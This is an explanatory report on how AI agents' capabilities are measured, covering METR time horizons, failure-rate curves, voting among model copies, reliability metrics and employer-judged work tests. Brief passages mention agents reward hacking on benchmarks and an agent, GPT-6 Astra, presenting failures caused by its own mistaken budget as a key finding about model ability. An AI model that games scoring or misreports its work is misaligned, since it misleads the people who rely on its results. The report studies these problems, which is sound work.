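The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who finished it, which keeps one slow person from counting too heavily. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 8 hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2.5 hours, whereas an ordinary average would give 3.7. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

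METR then puts a model in a scaffold and has it attempt each task about six to eight times, within a limit on tokens and time. Each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers check suspicious runs for *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

The last step is to fit a curve of the agent's success against the logarithm of human time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to this, for a task of length t:

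chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because a task of exactly that length gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1). The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance of success to 80% and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to what METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 imply.

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success rate |
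|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 100 hours | 22% |

This agent's 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, because it sometimes fails even short tasks. If β were 1, the 50% horizon would still be 12 hours, but the 80% horizon would be 3 hours.

### What the hours mean

The hours describe how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. The 88 hours that OpenAI's swarm spent on Navier–Stokes therefore don't show that it has an 88-hour horizon.

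METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would usually need less time.

An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, when the model had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra copies of GPT-5 would therefore have helped mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

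In a summary of the 2025 paper, METR (2025) observed that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. If so, length is a good measure of difficulty because it is close to what causes agents to fail. A team might be able to get around this weakness by giving each agent a shorter string of actions.

### From two seconds to at least 16 hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. When METR published its paper in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at about 50 minutes. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

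| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
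| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | none |

The first four rows are estimates from January 2026, when METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes, although the model was the same, which shows how much the figures depend on the tasks. For Opus 4.5, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gave the older figure of 4 hours 50 minutes. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised the 50% horizons of recent models by up to a quarter.

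METR was running out of hard tasks by the time it tested Opus 4.6. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and none took over 30 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks above eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that capable models become very hard to tell apart when there are so few tasks left for them to fail. This is why the interval around METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With Mythos Preview, METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

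The method can also give odd results near the end of the scale. When METR changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. With no failures on easy tasks, the curve could stay high for longer and then fall more steeply, so it crossed the 50% line sooner.

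Removing the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5, including one that it solved every time and Opus 4.5 never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

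### The November update

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned in April that METR's famous time horizon chart might soon be obsolete. METR responded on November 20 with results from a new set of tasks, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and more of them are open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

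The update puts the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025. Most of that acceleration was already visible in January, when METR introduced a set of tasks that gave a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

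Newsroom America reports that growth is still exponential on tasks where a program can check the answer, but that models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move to more creative tests but thought much more work was needed.

### How far to trust the human times

The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that took eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that the samples of people are too small to support the conclusions readers draw from the chart.

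METR's own analysis supports part of this. METR found that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. A task listed at 12 hours might really take four. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated, so the errors don't cancel out at the top of the scale. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

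Another correction works in the opposite direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's data to account for people who tried a task and failed. Leaving them out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since only the people who succeeded contribute a time. Counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

In the same reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That makes sense, because if every task really took twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single point on it. It could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people, because the errors in task length would then differ between easy and hard tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked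 METR for the data to check this.

### Is half good enough?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects to the 50% success threshold. A bank would not keep an employee who got half of her cases wrong, so an agent that completes long tasks only half the time may be of little use to an employer.

METR replies partly that very high reliability is hard to measure in practice. An agent with a true success rate of 99% fails on average once in a hundred attempts, so telling 99% from 97% takes a great many tasks. The tasks would also have to be very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. METR does publish 80% horizons, and it argues that horizons at higher reliability levels probably follow a similar trend, since the 80% horizons have grown at much the same pace as the 50% ones.

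That is more useful for judging progress than for deciding whether to use an agent. An employer who needs a 99% success rate gains little from knowing that the length of task agents can complete at that rate is rising if she doesn't know what that length is.

### Tidy tasks and real ones

METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. In its 2025 paper, it found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it later found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running a test. Horizons in other fields differed in length but showed similar exponential growth. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to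 differ by several orders of magnitude.

AI companies can check the chart against their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) showed how often coding agents succeeded at tasks the company's researchers gave them. OpenAI extended the data in a November post with the same main title. By October, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

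Success depended as much on the kind of work as on its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives averages for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

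Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* converts such data into 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The Google figure comes from a chart covering a single period, which Google DeepMind released with its Gemini Argon model. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

METR's formula gives a rough check on the OpenAI number. The calculation below treats every task in one of OpenAI's two groups as taking 2 hours 50 minutes and every task in the other as taking 5 hours 40 minutes (the geometric midpoints), then draws the curve through those two points.

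| OpenAI research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

This result rests on only two data points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Still, it is close to Naam's result and suggests that most of the progress was on long tasks that agents used to fail nearly every time. It also fits his finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend would predict. If this is right, METR can't assume that horizons at higher reliability levels grow at the same pace in real work as on its benchmark.

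### Why the two sets of figures differ

Naam reads METR's chart as showing that Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026, 15 times his figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google. The gaps grow to 33 and 41 times when he uses scores on other benchmarks to estimate where newer models would fall on METR's scale. But METR and OpenAI measured different things.

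| | METR's benchmark | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set, self-contained and clearly specified | Whatever researchers asked agents to do |
| Human time | Timed or estimated, for someone new to the project | Estimated |
| Judge of success | An automatic test, with human checks for cheating | An AI classifier |
| Exclusions | Tasks that METR found confusing or easy to cheat on | Tasks whose outcome was uncertain |
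| Change over time | Every model gets much the same tasks | Researchers delegate harder tasks as models improve |

The difference in human time could account for much of the gap. Naam notes that an expert in the field may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR has in mind. A task that METR puts at four hours might then take someone who knows the code 24 minutes, close to Naam's 16. This explanation works only if OpenAI's estimates are for such an expert, but in its September post OpenAI refers only to the time a human would take.

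The choice of tasks probably makes the agents at OpenAI look worse. Researchers give them half-explained jobs that depend on earlier conversations and on tools that sometimes break, whereas METR removes such problems from its tasks. The researchers' jobs also keep getting harder. OpenAI found that researchers delegated longer and more high-level work over the course of 2026, so the agents could have improved even if their success rate stayed the same.

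Other features of the data may also make the agents look more capable than they are. A classifier can label a result as good when it is only plausible, and TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. It is also unknown how the excluded tasks turned out.

Naam says the charts are wrong insofar as they are meant to portray the real world. The company data refute a common reading of METR's chart, that a model with a 12-hour horizon can take over a day and a half of a colleague's work. They are weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because METR had said that its tasks were cleaner than real work. But the company figures are much lower than METR's, and they are closer to what matters to an employer.

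In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so many of those successes came from a person and an agent working together.

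### Did any of this measure a team?

METR reports a time horizon for each model and describes each run as one agent working on one task. Two of the scaffolds it lists, Claude Code and Codex, can start subagents, so some runs may have involved more than one agent. METR has not published a separate time horizon for teams of agents.

The OpenAI data are harder to classify because the success rates don't distinguish tasks that one agent finished from tasks that several shared. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at the same time, and over a tenth had at least 16. Those counts include subagents that other agents had started, but a researcher's agents may be working on unrelated jobs rather than as a team. Naam's Google figure doesn't separate single-agent work from shared work either.

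Researchers could measure a team by running it on METR's tasks, fitting the same curve, and comparing the result with a single agent given the same token budget. A longer horizon for the team would be good evidence that teamwork adds capability. However, METR deliberately leaves out work that splits easily. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them side by side. It looks for tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. Teams did worst on this kind of task in the experiments with equal budgets. A team might therefore show no gain on METR's tasks and still be the best way to cover thirty countries in the cargo bike report.

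Cotra argues that the distinction fades as jobs get longer. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour, and splitting it among several people would only slow them down. A simple browser game takes a day, and its parts affect each other throughout. But a month-long software project usually divides into pieces such as a checkout page and an inventory panel, and a project that takes years nearly always does. If every long project could be divided this way, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the work.

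Cotra thinks having an orchestrator split a long project among subagents probably won't fully work. People on a large project benefit from a feel for the whole that no list of tasks captures, and dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs that feel might be a two-month task. If so, an orchestrator that can handle only 80 hours of work could not plan the project, however many capable subagents it had. But agents are cheap and will do tedious work, so they can keep far more detailed records than people do. Cotra therefore thinks the approach might work well for a surprisingly large class of software projects, though she is unsure how far it will go.

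Her colleague Tom has proposed measuring difficulty by *team time*, the calendar time that a large team of people would need. Suppose one programmer would take six months, or about 1,000 working hours, to build an online shop, and a well-organised team would take six weeks, or 240 working hours. The shop is a 1,000-hour task on METR's present scale but a 240-hour task in team time. The thousand maths problems would go from 1,000 hours to one. Team time measures only the time that adding more people could not save, so a team of agents with a long horizon in team time would have done more than divide up the work.

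Both scales depend on people having finished the task, or on someone being able to estimate how long it would take them. The hardest task a swarm has completed is the Navier–Stokes problem, which no person had settled, so there is no human time to compare it with.

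## How often do agents fail on long tasks, and can more agents reduce the failures?

An agent that looks dependable on short jobs can fail at almost all long ones. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the job. Its chance of finishing a 100-step job is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. For 500 steps, it is less than 1%.

In most real work, an agent that notices a mistake can often go back and fix it. If the agent fixes nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an unfixed mistake, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 90%. Extra agents could help in the same way, by catching mistakes that the first one missed.

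### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord applied this reasoning to METR's time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. If that risk, the *hazard rate*, is λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t is e^(−λt). At the 50% horizon, T50, the chance is one half, so λ must equal ln 2 ÷ T50. Putting that back into the formula gives

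P(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

The horizon then works like a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon. For a 90% success rate, tasks must be about a seventh as long as the 50% horizon, and for 99%, about a seventieth. Each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the length by about ten.

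The formula fit tolerably well when Ord wrote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and he judged the difference from the formula's 0.32 to be within the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put 80% horizons at between a quarter and a sixth of 50% horizons, so the formula already slightly overestimated 80% horizons.

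### The gap for Claude Opus 4.6

For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon at 50% success, the formula predicts a 3.9-hour horizon at 80% success, more than three times METR's estimate of about 70 minutes.

Hamilton (2026) had already found the same problem across METR's models. He used a *Weibull curve*, which has an extra number, k, that lets the hazard rate change during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI models were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6, while his estimate for people was 0.37. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard, and he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 4, 2026) that he had probably been wrong.

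The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. All three curves below have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and the last two also match METR's 80% horizon of 70 minutes.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 70 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 18 minutes | 15 minutes |
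| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds | 7 seconds |

The last row shows how poorly a 50% horizon predicts performance on work that has to be right 99 times in 100, and it shouldn't be read as a measurement. Ord notes that METR's curve and the Weibull can differ twentyfold at 99% reliability, and that the data give no reason to prefer either.

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is statistical, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten METR's whole curve. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves could cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and as much as double 80% horizons. Correcting for errors in the human times also narrows the gap, giving Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%. But a constant hazard would still predict an 80% horizon of almost two and a half hours, about twice the corrected figure.

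The gap also appears outside METR's tasks. OpenAI's internal figures for October 2026 imply a 50% horizon about eight times as long as the 80% horizon.

### Some tasks are easy and some are hopeless

Ord's new interpretation was that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. The curve could also be flat if some tasks are much harder for agents than others of the same length, a possibility he had mentioned in a footnote in 2025.

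Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within each task, with a half-life of 500 hours on half of its tasks and 2 hours on the other half. Across all its tasks, it would still have a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 28 minutes, not far from METR's results for Opus 4.6. On 12-hour tasks, it would nearly always succeed at those with the 500-hour half-life and nearly always fail at the rest.

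Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any METR-style curve with a steepness β of 1 or less (Opus 4.6 has about 0.6) could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. So for these curves, no amount of data on single runs would show whether the hazard falls during a task.

Repeating the same task can help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. This holds for any mix of tasks. If the hazard falls during a task, two successes in a row should be as hard as one success at a task more than twice as long. Zhao estimates that for a typical leading model in METR's newer data, they are as hard as one success at a task only 1.4 times as long. He also cites a finding by Merlet Echavarría that the horizon for one success is 2.3 to 2.4 times as long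 as the horizon for four in a row, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times as long.

Zhao finds no sign that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggest a rising hazard, as one would expect if early mistakes cause later ones. The newer data are less clear. When he kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten leading models showed a significant rise. A rising hazard could also mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to do it. Distinguishing between these explanations would take experiments that give agents the same task at several lengths.

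The evidence that tasks differ in kind is stronger. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. GPT-5's results fit this pattern, as it either always or never solved most tasks of about two hours.

### A million steps without a mistake

Extra agents can almost eliminate failures when an agent makes occasional random mistakes on a task that isn't too hard for it. The best demonstration is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In 2025, leading models working alone could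 usually solve it with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added.

Meyerson and colleagues used a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each copy received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the new position. Other copies answered the same prompt until one answer led every other by k votes.

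The benefit of this rule is easy to work out if there is one right answer, which each copy gives with probability p, and one wrong answer. A vote that the right answer wins contains some number of wrong votes and k more right ones. Swapping all the right and wrong votes produces a vote that the wrong answer wins. The original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped version, however many votes there were, so those are the odds that the right answer wins. Written as a probability,

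chance that a step is right = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

When p is 0.99, the odds that a single answer is correct are 99 to 1. Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies those odds by 99.

| Lead required (k) | Odds that a step is right | Chance of 1,048,575 steps without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | practically zero |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | practically zero |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 34% |
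| 4 | 96 million to 1 | 99% |

Reaching a lead of four takes about four votes per step on average, because the copies nearly always agree. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a job ten times as long needs only slightly more than ten times as many votes.

GPT-4.1 mini made a mistake on roughly one move in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

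Meyerson and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution to a problem that a single agent cannot solve. A single agent that can run code would solve the puzzle by writing a short program. They accept this point, and say that they chose the puzzle to test how far models can follow a plan without making a mistake. The "agents" are also single calls to a model without tools, and ordinary software passes the position from one call to the next. But the experiment does show that many unreliable calls can be combined into a very reliable system. The system gained no new skill, since every copy of the model could already work out the next move.

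### What the votes depend on

The steps have to be small because two copies that each write out 1,000 moves will rarely produce identical lists, so a vote between them may never settle. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, with p at 0.99 and a target of a 95% chance of success, giving each copy 100 moves instead of one would double the cost, and giving each copy 1,000 would multiply the cost by about 17,000.

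Someone also has to know how to divide the task. Here the researchers supplied the strategy in every prompt, so no copy had to plan. They have also tried a more general version in which agents propose ways to split a task and vote on them. It did well in early tests on multiplying large numbers, but that problem, like the first, has exact answers and well-known methods.

Finally, the copies must not make the same mistakes. Voting makes the right answer less likely to win on any step where a model is wrong more often than right. If copies get a step right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes cuts the chance of a correct result to 16%. One such step among a million would probably make the whole job fail.

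Towers of Hanoi produced few shared mistakes. When GPT-4.1 mini went through 10,000 sample moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, some moves were still much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced shared mistakes by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Beyond about 700 tokens, its error rate rose from around one in a thousand to around one in ten.

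### How much professional work is like this?

Parts of many office jobs meet these conditions. To handle a disputed card payment, an agent at the bank has to copy the amount, find the matching transaction and check whether the customer is still within the time limit for a refund. Each step is small, the bank already has a procedure, and software can compare the answers. Voting four times on each step would cost little compared with refunding the wrong person.

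Voting doesn't fit other parts of the same job. Two good replies to an angry customer won't match word for word, so another model would have to decide whether they mean the same thing, and it can make mistakes too. In the cargo bike report, copies could vote on the price printed on a web page, but if the page leaves out the battery, they will all report the same misleading price. Whether the company should enter the market is a single judgement, with no list of steps to vote on.

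Long projects are even harder because much of the work is figuring out the steps, as in METR's debugging tasks. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided finely enough. Voting would probably make much clerical work more reliable, but it would apply to only part of most professional jobs, and nobody has established how large that part is.

### Has reliability kept up with capability?

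An employer needs to know more than how often an agent succeeds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Five runs of every task, comparing results, actions and cost |
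| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Five rewordings of each task, tool failures 20% of the time, changed data formats |
| Predictability | Does it know when it has probably failed? | The agent rates its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | An AI judge looks for broken rules and rates how serious they are |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as a single agent on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research and file-handling tasks, and in τ-bench an agent serves simulated airline customers. They used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

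The consistency score for results is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. The score is meant to be separate from ability, so five successes out of five and five failures out of five both score 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability rose only slightly. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

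The results on predictability matter most to a manager deciding what to check. Recent models are better *calibrated*, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to how often they are right. But an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence still doesn't show which tasks it got wrong. Recent models were better at telling their successes from their failures on the airline tasks. On GAIA this ability did not improve noticeably, and some of the newest models were worse at it.

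The safety scores are more encouraging. The latest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is what the bank would worry about.

These findings are compatible with METR's 80% horizons growing about as fast as its 50% ones, because the two groups measure different things. An 80% horizon grows when an agent gets more tasks right, while Rabanser and colleagues try to remove that effect and measure how the agent behaves at whatever level of success it has. An agent can therefore complete longer tasks 80% of the time and still give no better warning of when it will fail. The Princeton results come from only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and robustness scores had little room to rise because many were already near the maximum. The results are good evidence that higher accuracy does not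 automatically bring the other qualities, but weaker evidence of how quickly those qualities are improving in general.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that unreliable coding assistants became popular because programmers read the code before using it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but they would not accept one that works alone.

### Agents that check other agents

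A company that wants to remove the person could have one agent review another's work. Suppose agents at the bank make 1,000 refund decisions and get 100 wrong. If the reviewing agent catches 80 of the mistakes and wrongly rejects 45 good decisions, it sends 125 cases to a person. Of the 875 it approves, 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%.

This only works if the reviewer catches what the first agent missed. In the Hanabi experiment, when one copy of Claude Opus 5.5 made a mistake, there was less than a one-in-five chance that either of the others got it right. A reviewer that caught only 18 of the bank's 100 mistakes would leave the error rate near 9%. The comparison is rough, because reviewing a finished answer may be easier than working it out again. But it suggests that a second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for an independent check.

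There is little direct evidence on how many mistakes an AI reviewer misses that a person would catch, which is what the bank would most like to know. The closest recent results are from tests that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Neither task is much like checking a refund, but both results suggest that an AI reviewer will be weakest where no clear standard exists.

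The material a reviewer sees matters as much as its ability. A reviewer that reads only the finished cargo bike report can't discover the missing footnote about the battery. Kim and colleagues estimated that teams with a check tend to lose less to coordination failures than teams without one, but their tests did not compare AI reviewers with people.

In its evaluations, METR uses models and keyword searches to flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, and people look for more. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs before anyone changes a score. The bank could likewise use agents to choose which cases a person reads. It would save more if the agents flagged fewer cases, but it would lose money on the mistakes they failed to flag.

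## Can these systems produce work that a client or employer would accept?

The number of cases the bank's staff would have to read also depends on how much of the agents' work is usable as it stands. Most benchmarks don't measure this well, because researchers tend to choose tasks that are easy to score. Since 2025, several groups have instead given AI systems the kind of work that people do for a living and judged the results as an employer or client would. The best scores range from 16% on one of these tests to 74% on another.

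### One employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could do its employees' work. In February 2026 one of its senior researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate his tasks, and the AI failed all of them. Epoch then assembled a larger set called the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Epoch gave each of six models about the same context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model worked alone, had one attempt at each task and got no human help.

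Epoch scored the AI systems' work on the criteria it would apply to an employee's, with 100% meaning that it could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, a mistake that a busy manager could easily have missed. Fable 5.1 made a more visible mistake. Epoch gave it many examples of the institute's house style and asked for a graphic, but the model included so much information that the chart was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean,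 simple one.

The models were generally better at coding and data analysis than at work that involved judgement or inferring a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

An employer usually needs work that meets every requirement, so a score of 65% does not mean the models are two-thirds of the way to doing these jobs. The criteria they met may also have been the easier ones. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements, and an agent meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 1% of its work will meet all ten. If it meets each requirement 90% of the time, the share rises to 35%, and at 99% it rises to 90%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how an agent can improve for a long time without producing much usable work, and then become useful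 quite suddenly.

Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from its test and now partly automates it in its daily work. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models can do, the average score will understate how much of the work AI has taken over.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which then topped its index of general AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard for an employee.

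Eleven tasks at one small institute can't represent office work in general, but another Epoch test found a similar weakness in open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents tried to invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best effort achieved 15% of the improvement the human researchers had found. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", as GPT-6 Astra did with its faulty experiment.

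### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers work for many clients. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with Scale AI, a data company, from 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the hiring platform Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and another wanted a new arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". The projects took the freelancers an average of 29 hours and cost the clients about $600 each. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that the index leans towards multimedia work because its developers selected projects whose results people could judge by looking or listening.

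An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three people then compare the result with the freelancer's version, as a reasonable client would, and decide whether it fails, meets or exceeds the standard. The *automation rate* is the share of projects where at least two of the three judges decide that the agent's work meets or exceeds the standard. According to Scale Labs, the judges agree 94.4% of the time.

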